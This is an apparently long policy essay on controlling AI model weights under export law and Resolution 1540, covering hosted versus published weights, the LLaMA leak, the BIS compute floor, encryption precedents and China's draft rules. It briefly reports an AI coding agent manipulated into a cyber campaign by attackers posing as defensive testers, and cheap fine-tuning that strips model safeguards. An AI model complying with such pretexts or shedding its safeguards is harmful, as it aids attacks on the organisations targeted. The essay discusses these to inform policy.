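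Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If the report is right, distillation was part of the reason. Distillation is a serious worry for a government trying to preserve a lead over a rival, but a terrorist group would gain less from it. The group would need chips and engineers to train a copy on the model's answers, and if the model was willing to answer questions about weapons, the group could simply ask them. If safeguards blocked those questions, they would also keep the answers out of the copy's training data, although the copy might still improve at chemistry or at planning experiments.

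A control list could cover any model trained on a listed model's answers until someone has tested it. Proving the connection would be difficult. The web contains a lot of model-written text, so a developer can train on a rival's answers without meaning to. A workable entry would probably have to cover only deliberate, large-scale collection of a model's answers, and the evidence for that would mostly be in the original developer's logs.

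### How other governments reacted

At a lunch during the G7 summit in June, attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron said it would hurt American AI companies, as well as the economies that build on their models, if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". According to the National Law Review article that reports his remarks, nothing about the June order appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

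Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They think training a leading model is beyond most countries, so they recommend negotiating guarantees of access in advance, with more domestic computing power and open-weight models as a hedge. Running a model domestically would require a copy of its weights, so a government that cut off online access could increase foreign demand for those weights.

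The evidence that this has happened is still weak. Macron's warning was a remark over lunch, and Chinese open-weight models were popular well before June because they are cheap and anyone can download them. But the order gave every foreign customer a new reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off. A shift to such models would undermine a control meant to stop weapons, because no developer can screen or monitor the use of a downloaded model.

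### What a duty aimed at non-state actors should cover

Controlling only the file containing the weights would leave people free to misuse a model online, which already happens. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators did not need the weights to do this. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and that the operators got it to comply by presenting the work as defensive testing.

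A licence requirement for foreign users would probably not have stopped the group behind the campaign, because a group that lies to a model about its purpose can also lie about its nationality. Anthropic was able to discover the campaign because the model ran on a service the company could monitor.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who might use a weapon. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The June order would have cut off a British vaccine researcher, but would have let someone like Ivins keep his account if Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart by nationality.

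Paragraph 3(a) of Resolution 1540 offers a better basis for controlling online use than paragraph 3(d), which deals with exports. Paragraph 3(a) requires states to secure related materials while they are in use, and a model answering questions on a server is in use. A government could therefore require anyone who hosts a listed model to screen requests about weapons, watch for attempts to get round the screening and close the accounts responsible. These requirements would cover every user, including domestic users. Existing export law may also cover some answers. An answer that gave a foreigner controlled details of how to produce a listed toxin would presumably be a transfer of technology, even if a model wrote it.

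One objection is that safeguards fail. If someone published a reliable way to make a hosted model explain how to produce a nerve agent, a government could not wait for the developer to design a better filter. It would need the power to have the model switched off within hours. The danger would be the same at home and abroad, so the model should be switched off for everyone, and a domestic safety law would suit that purpose better than an export licence. The law could require the government to give the developer its evidence in writing and to lift the suspension once independent tests showed that the repair worked.

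A government would also need a standard for using such a power. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do and controlling it simply because it has a sensitive capability. He thinks the argument for acting on capability alone is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. This argument is strongest for the weights themselves, since a leak is permanent. A developer can withdraw remote access, though it cannot recall answers the model has already given, so a government can reasonably ask for more evidence before suspending a service than before blocking export of the weights.

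Some legitimate users, such as a laboratory developing a treatment for nerve-agent poisoning, need the model without its safeguards. The letter of 26 June is a reasonable starting point for them, because it cleared named organisations together with their foreign staff. A government could extend that approach to organisations abroad, checking each one's security, its need for the unrestricted model and how it chooses the people who use it. The developer could keep the weights on its own servers and close the account if something went wrong.

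## Weights that are already public

Once weights are on the open internet, neither the developer nor a government can cut off access to them as they could with a hosted model. With a hosted model, the developer can close a customer's account, and a government can order the developer to switch the model off. All four duties in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 depend on a holder whom the state can find and give orders to, and a public file has no such holder.

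Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, according to the National Law Review, but nobody can tell from that figure how many copies exist or who has them. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and one person can download it once and pass it to fifty others. A state cannot secure or physically protect copies in unknown hands. Guarding the copies it could find would achieve little, because a thief can download the same file for free. Customs and licensing officers have no shipment to stop, since anyone who wants the weights can download them from home.

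A government that exempts published weights from its control list, as the American entry did and China's draft would, probably also frees itself from any legal duty to account for them or secure them.

### The LLaMA leak

Developers chose to publish most of the weights that are now public. Leaks have been much rarer, and the best-known one shows how little time there is to react. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and gave approved researchers the weights under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down because people who download a file also share pieces of it with each other. At two bytes per parameter, the four models together came to about 235 gigabytes.

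By the middle of March, programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops, and a Stanford group had shown how to turn the smallest into a passable chatbot for less than $600. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that helped people get the files, which removed some links but did not stop the torrent. The leak became much less important in July 2023, when Meta published a successor, Llama 2, that almost anyone could download and use commercially.

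No known weapons plot depended on LLaMA. Training the largest version took roughly 5.5 × 10^23 operations, about half a percent of the diffusion rule's threshold, so ECCN 4E091 would not have covered it. A leak of a listed model would raise a legal question that the LLaMA leak did not.

### Whether leaked weights stay controlled

US export law treats technology as published, and so no longer controlled, once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. If a thief uploads a listed model to a torrent site, one reading is that the model is now published because anyone can download it, so the control ends. The other reading is that only the owner can lift the restrictions on distribution, so the stolen file is still restricted however many people have it.

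The second reading, under which leaked weights stay controlled, seems better, because otherwise the law would treat a thief who uploads the file for everyone more leniently than one who sells it to a single buyer. But US regulations forbid people to store, use or forward an item when they know that someone exported it illegally. Under this reading, thousands of students who downloaded leaked weights out of curiosity could be breaking the law, as could a safety researcher who wanted to find out how dangerous the model was.

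Drafters could specify in the entry itself that weights released without the owner's permission stay controlled, and that the government will pursue whoever took them and any company that hosts or sells them. They could also exempt researchers who report what they hold. These rules would not undo the release, but they would give a large cloud company a clear reason to refuse to run the weights.

### What the diffusion rule left out

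The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never tried to control published weights, and in January 2025 it gave several reasons. No open-weight model was then known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, citing AI safety research by small groups and leading translation software that small companies had built on open models. It promised to keep monitoring the risks.

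The exemption appeared in the control list entry and at the end of Supplement No. 10, the security guidelines for approved data centres. There the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that nothing in the guidelines applied to the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The word "intentional" suggests that BIS did not mean to excuse leaks, but the sentence applied only to the guidelines.

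A developer needed a licence to give a listed model to one bank in Mumbai, but needed no permission to post the model's weights publicly, where the same bank could download them. BIS could defend this difference while open models were well behind closed ones. But BIS also warned that terrorists might permanently keep the abilities of a diverted model, and that warning applies equally to a group that downloads public weights.

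BIS also exempted much of what people build on published weights. Under the entry, someone could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 training operations, or a quarter of the amount needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. These figures correct the 10^25 and 10% stated earlier. The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10^25, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* uses the entry's figure, which would have had legal force. For comparison, 2.5 × 10^25 operations is about eleven times the compute used to train the genome model Evo 2. A developer could also train a new model on a published model's answers without counting the published model's training toward the new model's total.

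### How the floor rises

Another note to the entry narrowed the control as open models improved. It exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most efficient published methods would require to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model therefore needed a licence only if its training compute exceeded both that amount and the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations.

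Suppose the largest closed model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. While the best published model is only as good as one trained with 5 × 10^25, the floor is below the 10^26 threshold and has no effect, so every closed model at or above the threshold is controlled. Once someone publishes a model as good as one trained with 4 × 10^26, only closed models between 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 remain controlled. If the next published model is as good as one trained with 6 × 10^26, nothing is controlled until someone trains a closed model with more operations than that.

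The effect over several years depends on how quickly open models catch up. The table assumes that the largest closed model is initially trained with 10^26 operations, that this figure quadruples each year, and that open models reach the same level after a fixed delay using equally efficient methods. The growth rate is an assumption, though BIS wrote that developers were increasing their scale by several multiples a year.

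| Year | Largest closed model | Floor, open models eight months behind | Floor, open models four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |

In year three, a fixed threshold alone would cover models across a 64-fold range of training compute. Adding the floor narrows that range to 2.5-fold if open models are eight months behind and 1.6-fold if they are four months behind. Each model also stops being controlled once open models catch up with it, so an exporter refused a licence in January might not need one by September.

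BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. That is sensible, but the note measured compute instead of capability, and a model trained with more compute is not always more capable. The largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train, by the estimate that ChinaTalk cites. If the best published model took only that many and its methods were public, the floor would be far below 10^26. A closed model trained inefficiently with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then still need a licence, even if it was worse than the published one.

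The opposite error was also possible, because under the note the floor should not fall when training methods improved. Suppose the floor is 3 × 10^26 operations when a researcher publishes a method that halves the compute needed for training. A company uses it to train a closed model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which would have taken 5 × 10^26 before. That model is better than any public one but is exempt because its training compute is below the floor. BIS wanted to give exporters certainty, which is a fair aim, but it meant that models like this one could be exempt.

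A leak would have made things worse. If a stolen model counted as published, a single theft of the best closed model would have raised the floor for control above nearly every other model, freeing them all from control. If it did not count, companies would have needed licences for models weaker than one that anyone could download from a torrent site.

The benchmarks are the larger problem for a rule about weapons, because the widely used ones mostly test mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A closed model trained on unpublished pathogen data could fall under the floor only because a public model needed more compute to become good at mathematics. A government that instead tested models and listed them by name could remove one from the list when a public model gave the same help with weapons.

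### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier, the National Law Review reports. In July, CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model it described as about six months older.

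These figures measure slightly different things. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so those releases were closer to four months apart than six. Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are, because their developers can train for questions they have seen. All the estimates count from public release, but a company has a closed model for some time before releasing it, so a thief who stole the weights early would gain more than the published gap suggests.

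None of these estimates gives a separate gap for the biology and chemistry that matter for weapons. The most direct evidence is from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before publishing it by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible in biology. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model released that April, and only slightly better than other open models. On that evidence, open models were at least four months behind closed ones in biology. But this was a single test, run by the company that wanted to publish the model, and it is now more than a year old.

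Public models look more worrying when judged by general ability. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under the stronger protections it uses for models that might cross its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anyone can now download GLM-5.2, which lacks those protections and which CAISI considers about as capable overall. GLM-5.2 may know less virology than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic may have been overcautious. Still, it would be surprising if every public model were safely below the level that worried Anthropic.

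The idea of a gap between open and closed models makes little sense for specialised biological models, because some of the best are already open. The Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights after excluding viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. This is a partial safeguard, but anyone with suitable sequences can train the model further. Public estimates of a gap for chemistry are even harder to find.

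### What a few months of delay are worth

If an equal open model appears eight months after a closed one, then a perfect control on the closed weights buys at most eight months. It may buy less against groups that have other ways of getting similar help. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by giving each group a constant chance per year, λ, of finding an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the weights. If an open model ends the wait after L years, the average delay is:

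average delay = (1 − e^(−λL)) ÷ λ

Commey's baseline assumes that well-resourced adversaries would need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders about 1.43 years. These values are illustrative, not measured. If an open model is eight months behind the controlled one, the control delays adversaries by 5.9 months and defenders by 6.4 months. If it is four months behind, the delays are 3.4 and 3.6 months. A small group with no other way to get a substitute is delayed by the full eight or four months.

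Commey warns that withholding a model can hurt defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at. This concern is serious for software, where thousands of maintainers need good tools to find and fix flaws. It is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because a vaccine laboratory can usually do its work through the developer's hosted service. Commey also expects opportunistic attackers to have few substitutes for a withheld model, and Resolution 1540 was mainly written to stop such people.

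An eight-month delay removes less than 7% of the time a group could use a capability in the ten years after it first appears. The delay's value therefore depends on what governments do in those months. Suppose a defence takes six months on average to put in place, again with a constant chance of finishing in any given month. The defence has a 74% chance of being ready before the open model if the delay is eight months, and 49% if the delay is four. For a defence that takes two years on average, the chances are 28% and 15%. All four figures are optimistic for a vaccine, which cannot be ready in the first month.

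A control on closed weights could give a government time to test a model, warn companies that sell DNA and tighten existing checks. It would rarely give it time to pass a law or build a stockpile. The extra time seems enough to justify requiring developers to secure their weights, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. It is a weaker reason to refuse licences to respectable foreign customers who will be able to download a similar model by next summer.

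### Asking hosts to remove files

A government can ask the websites that host a dangerous model to take it down. Hugging Face, the largest such site, had more than two million public models by 2025, as Gomes notes, so persuading one company could affect a lot of downloads. But other people keep copies. When Runway deleted its popular image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, copies that other users had uploaded stayed available there.

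The US government has already tried to control public files for printable guns. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed posted the design for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told it to remove the files because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the design more than 100,000 times and put it on file-sharing sites. After years of litigation, US export rules now control some ready-to-print gun files even when they are on the internet. American law therefore has a model for controlling a public file, though printable gun designs remain easy to find.

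Large models are somewhat easier to suppress than gun designs. A gun design takes up a few megabytes, while a model of 2 terabytes takes almost two days to download at 100 megabits a second and needs about 30 H100 chips to run. Removing the convenient copies would deter some people, particularly in the first hours after a leak. Smaller models spread more easily, and many now run on ordinary computers.

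Gomes bases his warning about unmonitored use on smuggled chips and office staff using forbidden chatbots, which are weak evidence about people who want weapons. But the warning suggests that the companies that run open models are a better target for controls than the weight files. Many users send requests to these companies and never download a model. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different models. A government could require the companies that run those models to screen requests about weapons, as it might require of the original developers. This would cover only people who lack their own chips.

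### Controlling new versions

A state could leave the published model uncontrolled but control more dangerous versions that people make from it. The diffusion rule did this only for very large amounts of further training, and only if the new version was not itself published. The changes that matter for misuse take far less training. Gomes cites work showing that as few as ten examples, at a cost of under $0.20, can undo a model's safeguards. Gomes also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen examples can do it in minutes.

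Training a model on ten examples of 500 tokens each, repeated ten times, means processing 50,000 tokens. If the model uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for each token, this takes about 6 × 10^17 operations, roughly one 40-millionth of what the rule allows. No compute threshold could distinguish this from the harmless retraining that businesses do every day.

An entry based on data would work better because it could cover any version trained on listed pathogen or weapons data, however little compute the training took. Universities and companies would have records and a reason to comply, but someone working alone at home would have neither, so the measure would mainly stop reputable laboratories from publishing a dangerous version by mistake. The entry would also need to be narrow, because governments build on these models. Singapore's national model SEA-LION and the UAE's K2 Think both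 use Qwen as a base, according to the National Law Review.

### Acting against possession with intent

A state can prosecute people who misuse public weights even if it cannot control every copy. Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already obliges states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A state could add an offence of possessing or retraining a model in order to build such a weapon.

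Some laws go further and punish possession alone. In 2015, New South Wales made it an offence to possess, without authority, digital blueprints for making guns, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. That is workable because few people have a lawful use for such a file. Nearly everyone who has the weights of a general model, however, uses them for something harmless.

Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to hold, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Prosecutors have won many cases under it, often against people who had also expressed support for violence. But in 2017 a jury acquitted a student who had a copy of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a notorious bomb-making manual that is still easy to find. A similar offence for weights would require millions of people to explain why they have them.

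A 1999 American law is a better starting point. It punishes anyone who teaches or distributes instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction if they intend the information to be used in a violent federal crime. Prosecuting a similar offence for models would require evidence of intent, such as messages, purchases of precursors, or a set of training examples about dispersing nerve agents. The offence would let police intervene earlier once they had a suspect, but it would not help them find one, because a person who runs a model at home leaves no log for anyone else to read.

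### Guarding the physical steps

States can still control the uranium, chemicals and viruses that a model cannot supply, and paragraph 3 already requires them to. This is most reassuring for nuclear weapons, because even a perfect design cannot produce a bomb without fissile material. Enriched uranium and plutonium are very hard to make, and governments guard most of what exists.

Similar controls have worked unevenly where the materials are more common. Recipes for methamphetamine have circulated for decades. In 2006 the United States restricted sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy used to make the drug, and police found far fewer small laboratories. The number then rose again as buyers learned to spread their purchases over many shops, and Mexican producers supplied much of the market using a different chemical process. The designers of the FGC-9, a printable gun released in 2020, likewise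 planned it so that people in Europe could avoid buying regulated gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar have since used it in combat. Ammunition remains harder to make at home, so controls on it still do some good.

Biology has the weakest physical controls and may be where models help most. Many companies that make DNA to order check each request against known dangerous sequences, but for years most governments did not require it. Researchers at MIT tested this screening, with the FBI's approval, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of the 38 companies they tried sent them. A buyer would still have needed considerable skill to assemble the fragments into a virus. But a state worried about weights it can't recall could require every DNA supplier to screen its orders and customers, and test suppliers in the same way.

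## Controlling the next public release

A government that wants to control a model's weights has to do so before the developer publishes them. After that, controls on the weights no longer help, though DNA screening and guards on fissile material still do. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

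### Four ways to write the rule

The simplest rule exempts publication, as ECCN 4E091 did. Developers know what they are allowed to do, and officials don't have to decide which releases are too dangerous. But under this rule a developer may publish a model that it would need a licence to send to a foreign bank.

A government could instead treat publication as an export and license it. Licensing officials normally ask who will receive an item, but anyone with an internet connection could download published weights. Conditions on storage and re-export would have no effect, so the officials would be deciding whether the model was safe for anyone to have. The drafters would also have to settle whether uploading weights to a domestic server is an export. The American encryption rules of December 1996 treated such an upload of encryption software as an export unless the uploader took steps to block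 foreign downloads.

Testing before release addresses the danger more directly. A domestic law could require developers above some threshold to let a government laboratory examine a model before they published it. These tests would have to be stricter than those for a hosted model, because the developer could not withdraw the model if the laboratory turned out to be wrong. The laboratory would need to consider what people could do with the weights after further training, or with tools that do not exist yet.

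A government could also use the test results to decide how open a release may be. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of release that depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The lowest tier might allow only hosted access, the next might add copies for vetted laboratories, and the highest would allow anyone to download the model. OpenAI tried a version of this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest model in February and the largest in November. Copies given to vetted laboratories can leak, though, as LLaMA's weights did. If a model is dangerous enough to need a middle tier, the vetted researchers should probably use it at a secure site instead of receiving a copy.

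### What the export control regimes exclude

A government that wanted to license the publication of model weights would face a standard exclusion in export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists do not cover technology or software "in the public domain", which means available without restrictions, other than copyright, on further dissemination. The Australia Group and the regimes for nuclear and missile technology have similar exclusions for technology. If members of these regimes listed weights without changing the exclusions, the entry would stop applying to a model once its developer had published it.

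It is less clear whether the exclusion protects the act of publishing. Read literally, it covers technology that someone has already made available, so it would not cover a model that is still only on its developer's servers. US regulations resolve this doubt in the publisher's favour for most technology, because they treat posting something on the open internet as publishing it.

The Dutch government took the stricter view of research by Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Officials told him that he needed an export licence to send his paper to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. In 2013 a court in Haarlem agreed with the government that the exclusions for public information and basic research did not apply. An appeal court set that judgment aside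 on procedural grounds in 2015, so the legal point is still open. Still, at least one government has read the existing rules as letting it require a licence for a publication that might help someone make a biological weapon.

A government that wanted certainty could write an exception into its own law, as the United States did for encryption in the 1990s and later for some printable gun files. It would not need the other regime members to agree, because national lists can go further than the common ones.

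### Bernstein, Junger and the First Amendment

In the United States, the larger obstacle may be the constitutional protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The closest precedents for requiring a licence to publish weights are two cases about encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program.

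Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him the program was a munition and he needed a licence to publish its source code. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that ruling by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, so the First Amendment applied. It also found the licensing scheme to be an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for the final decision and did not allow court review.

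Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department would let him export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but said he would need a licence for an electronic copy. He sued and lost in the district court, but the Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas in it. It added that a court should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it.

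Neither case produced a final ruling against the controls. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The Sixth Circuit sent *Junger* back to the lower court because of the same changes. *Junger* is still binding in the Sixth Circuit's four states, but not in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit and is where most of the leading American developers are based.

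Courts have protected source code mainly because programmers write it partly for other programmers to read. That reason does not carry over easily to weights, which a training program produces and nobody can read. Weights are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the *Bernstein* majority expressly declined to address. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study, test and build on them, as is normal in scientific exchange. A court could also protect weights as information, much as it might protect a table of measurements.

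Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should have First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems right, since the protections would also make for better regulation. The *Bernstein* opinion suggests some possible protections. The law could define what counts as material help with a weapon, give the laboratory perhaps 60 days to test a model, and let the developer publish if the government had not objected by then. If the government did object, it would have to give reasons and defend them promptly before a judge. Some of the evidence would be secret, so the judge would need clearance.

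The scope of the control would also matter. In 2001 another federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the underlying law targeted what the program did, not the ideas in it. A restriction on named models that had failed a weapons test could be defended on similar grounds. A licence requirement for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be harder to justify, because it would restrict many harmless models.

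### How the encryption controls ended

American export rules in the early 1990s generally allowed only weak encryption to leave the country without special permission. A common limit was a 40-bit key, which allows about a trillion combinations. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, and companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

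Several things undermined these limits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. Banks and online shops needed stronger encryption. Foreign companies were willing to supply it, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American software companies complained that they were losing sales while foreign buyers got strong encryption anyway. Congress was considering bills to relax the rules, and the government risked losing in court.

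On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department began allowing companies to export most commercial encryption products after a single technical review. It also let people publish encryption source code without waiting for approval, as long as they told the department where to find it. The litigation probably contributed to this change, though no court had forced it.

The episode is a poor guide to weights in one respect, because a leading model is much harder to recreate than an encryption program, but the commercial pressure would be much the same. If foreign developers published models that were nearly as good, American companies would argue, with some justification, that a control was losing them customers without protecting anyone.

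### China's automatic licence

China's draft is closest to the American encryption rule of 2000. The catalogue would not cover weights that are already public. A developer publishing a covered model for the first time would need a licence but would get it automatically. In published answers on the draft, the commerce ministry's spokesperson called this *ji bao ji chu*, roughly "file and export". Global Times, a state newspaper, reports in English that such exports could go ahead "upon registration".

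The government would get notice of a release before it happened, which the American exemption did not require. But the spokesperson did not mention any safety test that a model would have to pass. Unless officials could stop the automatic licence when they saw a problem, the filing would record a dangerous release without preventing it. The government would also get no later filings for those weights, because they would then be in the public domain.

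Automatic licensing presumably would not help developers whose models the draft bans from export outright, such as those trained on "core data". Developers cannot yet rely on it for other models either, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the easier procedures depend on the final catalogue, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December.

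The interim registration gives some idea of how the system might work. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a social media account run by the state broadcaster, which announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The requirement had taken effect at most six days earlier. Two quick cases publicised by a state outlet do not show how the ministry would treat a model that worried it. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks it is unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. He also thinks the paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

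The draft may already be changing what developers do. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion for public technology gives companies a reason to rush to release large models before the rule is final. But Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that some companies have become more careful. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models, and Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

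It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from the draft, which would ban the export of certain AI hacking tools. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself. In August, two months before the draft appeared, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. None of these steps concerned biology, though Ding and Anderson quote Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, as expecting models' biological abilities to become harmful "soon".

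### American policy on open weights

US policy has favoured open weights under two administrations. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised President Biden that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice of open or closed release to developers and directed agencies to encourage open models.

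The administration has kept to that position even as it has grown more worried about closed models. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government testing before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the resulting framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its exact terms.

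On these accounts, an American company could publish a model with dangerous biological knowledge before the government had tested it. The exemption is understandable as industrial policy, since officials want American alternatives to Chinese open models. As a safety rule it is backwards, because it exempts models that nobody can recall once they are published, while the government would still test those that a developer can switch off.

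*The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-weight AI is not among the 15 technologies that the White House lists as critical to national security. Little can be concluded from the omission, which could reflect indifference or a wish not to regulate. In the most recent and clearer statement, a White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" open-weight models (*Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*).

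That support does not extend to Chinese models. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials had not restricted the models themselves. A disclosure rule might embarrass a company such as Airbnb, but it would not affect someone seeking a weapon.

### The case for restricting releases

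Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use them for anything they later learn to do with them. If testers missed a dangerous ability, the release cannot be undone. Holding back a harmless model for three months loses three months of its benefits, so when the possible harm is an epidemic, it makes sense to accept many unnecessary delays to avoid one bad release.

Safeguards do not solve the problem, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model, and that standard tests may not reveal the damage. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

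They also object that each company decides for itself what to release, so one developer may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one after hardly any testing. A common rule would stop the least careful company from setting the standard for everyone.

According to Reuters, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that increasingly capable open models could help people use publicly available information to develop biological weapons. His company sells access to closed models and would benefit from a restriction on open ones. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose letter urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions", also has a commercial interest, because his company sells the chips that open models run on. Both arguments still deserve an answer on their merits.

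### The case for leaving developers free to publish

Supporters of open release say it improves security because outsiders can examine the model and defenders can adapt it. Nvidia and dozens of partners founded the Open Secure AI Alliance on this basis in July 2026. According to Shivam's summary, they believe security teams need systems they can inspect, customise and run on their own machines. The argument is strong for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. It is weaker for pathogens, because outside researchers who discover that a published model gives dangerous advice about a virus can't take the model back from people who have already downloaded it.

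Poorer countries have a better case for open weights. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips needed for AI. By his figures, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. A country that can't train its own model can still download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own language and laws. Without open weights, it would depend on foreign companies, and a foreign government can suddenly cut off access, as the order to Anthropic in June showed.

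A narrow control would leave most of this intact, because few models that such countries can run on ordinary servers are likely to be weapons-capable. The exceptions are specialised biological models, which can be small and useful to a public health laboratory. A government that stopped their publication should give those laboratories reliable hosted access, perhaps free of charge and through more than one country.

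Gomes's warning that restriction drives users out of sight applies mainly where those users have no alternative. He expects monitored, subsidised cloud access to keep more people in view, though he still prefers to put the controls in the chips. He also notes that researchers have removed safeguards from closed models that customers are allowed to retrain. However, the developers of those models can inspect the training data and cancel the service.

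The hardest objection to controlling public releases is that a rival will publish a similar model anyway. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times more per token. If only the United States stopped its developers from publishing models, many users would download Chinese ones.

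This objection depends on what Chinese developers publish. If they keep releasing models as capable as the one an American company wants to release, a US refusal to allow that release achieves almost nothing. But Alibaba has just withheld its best model, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear misuse by non-state actors. Since only a few companies in the two countries can train such models, an understanding between the two governments on biological testing would remove much of the objection, even without settling their wider rivalry over AI.

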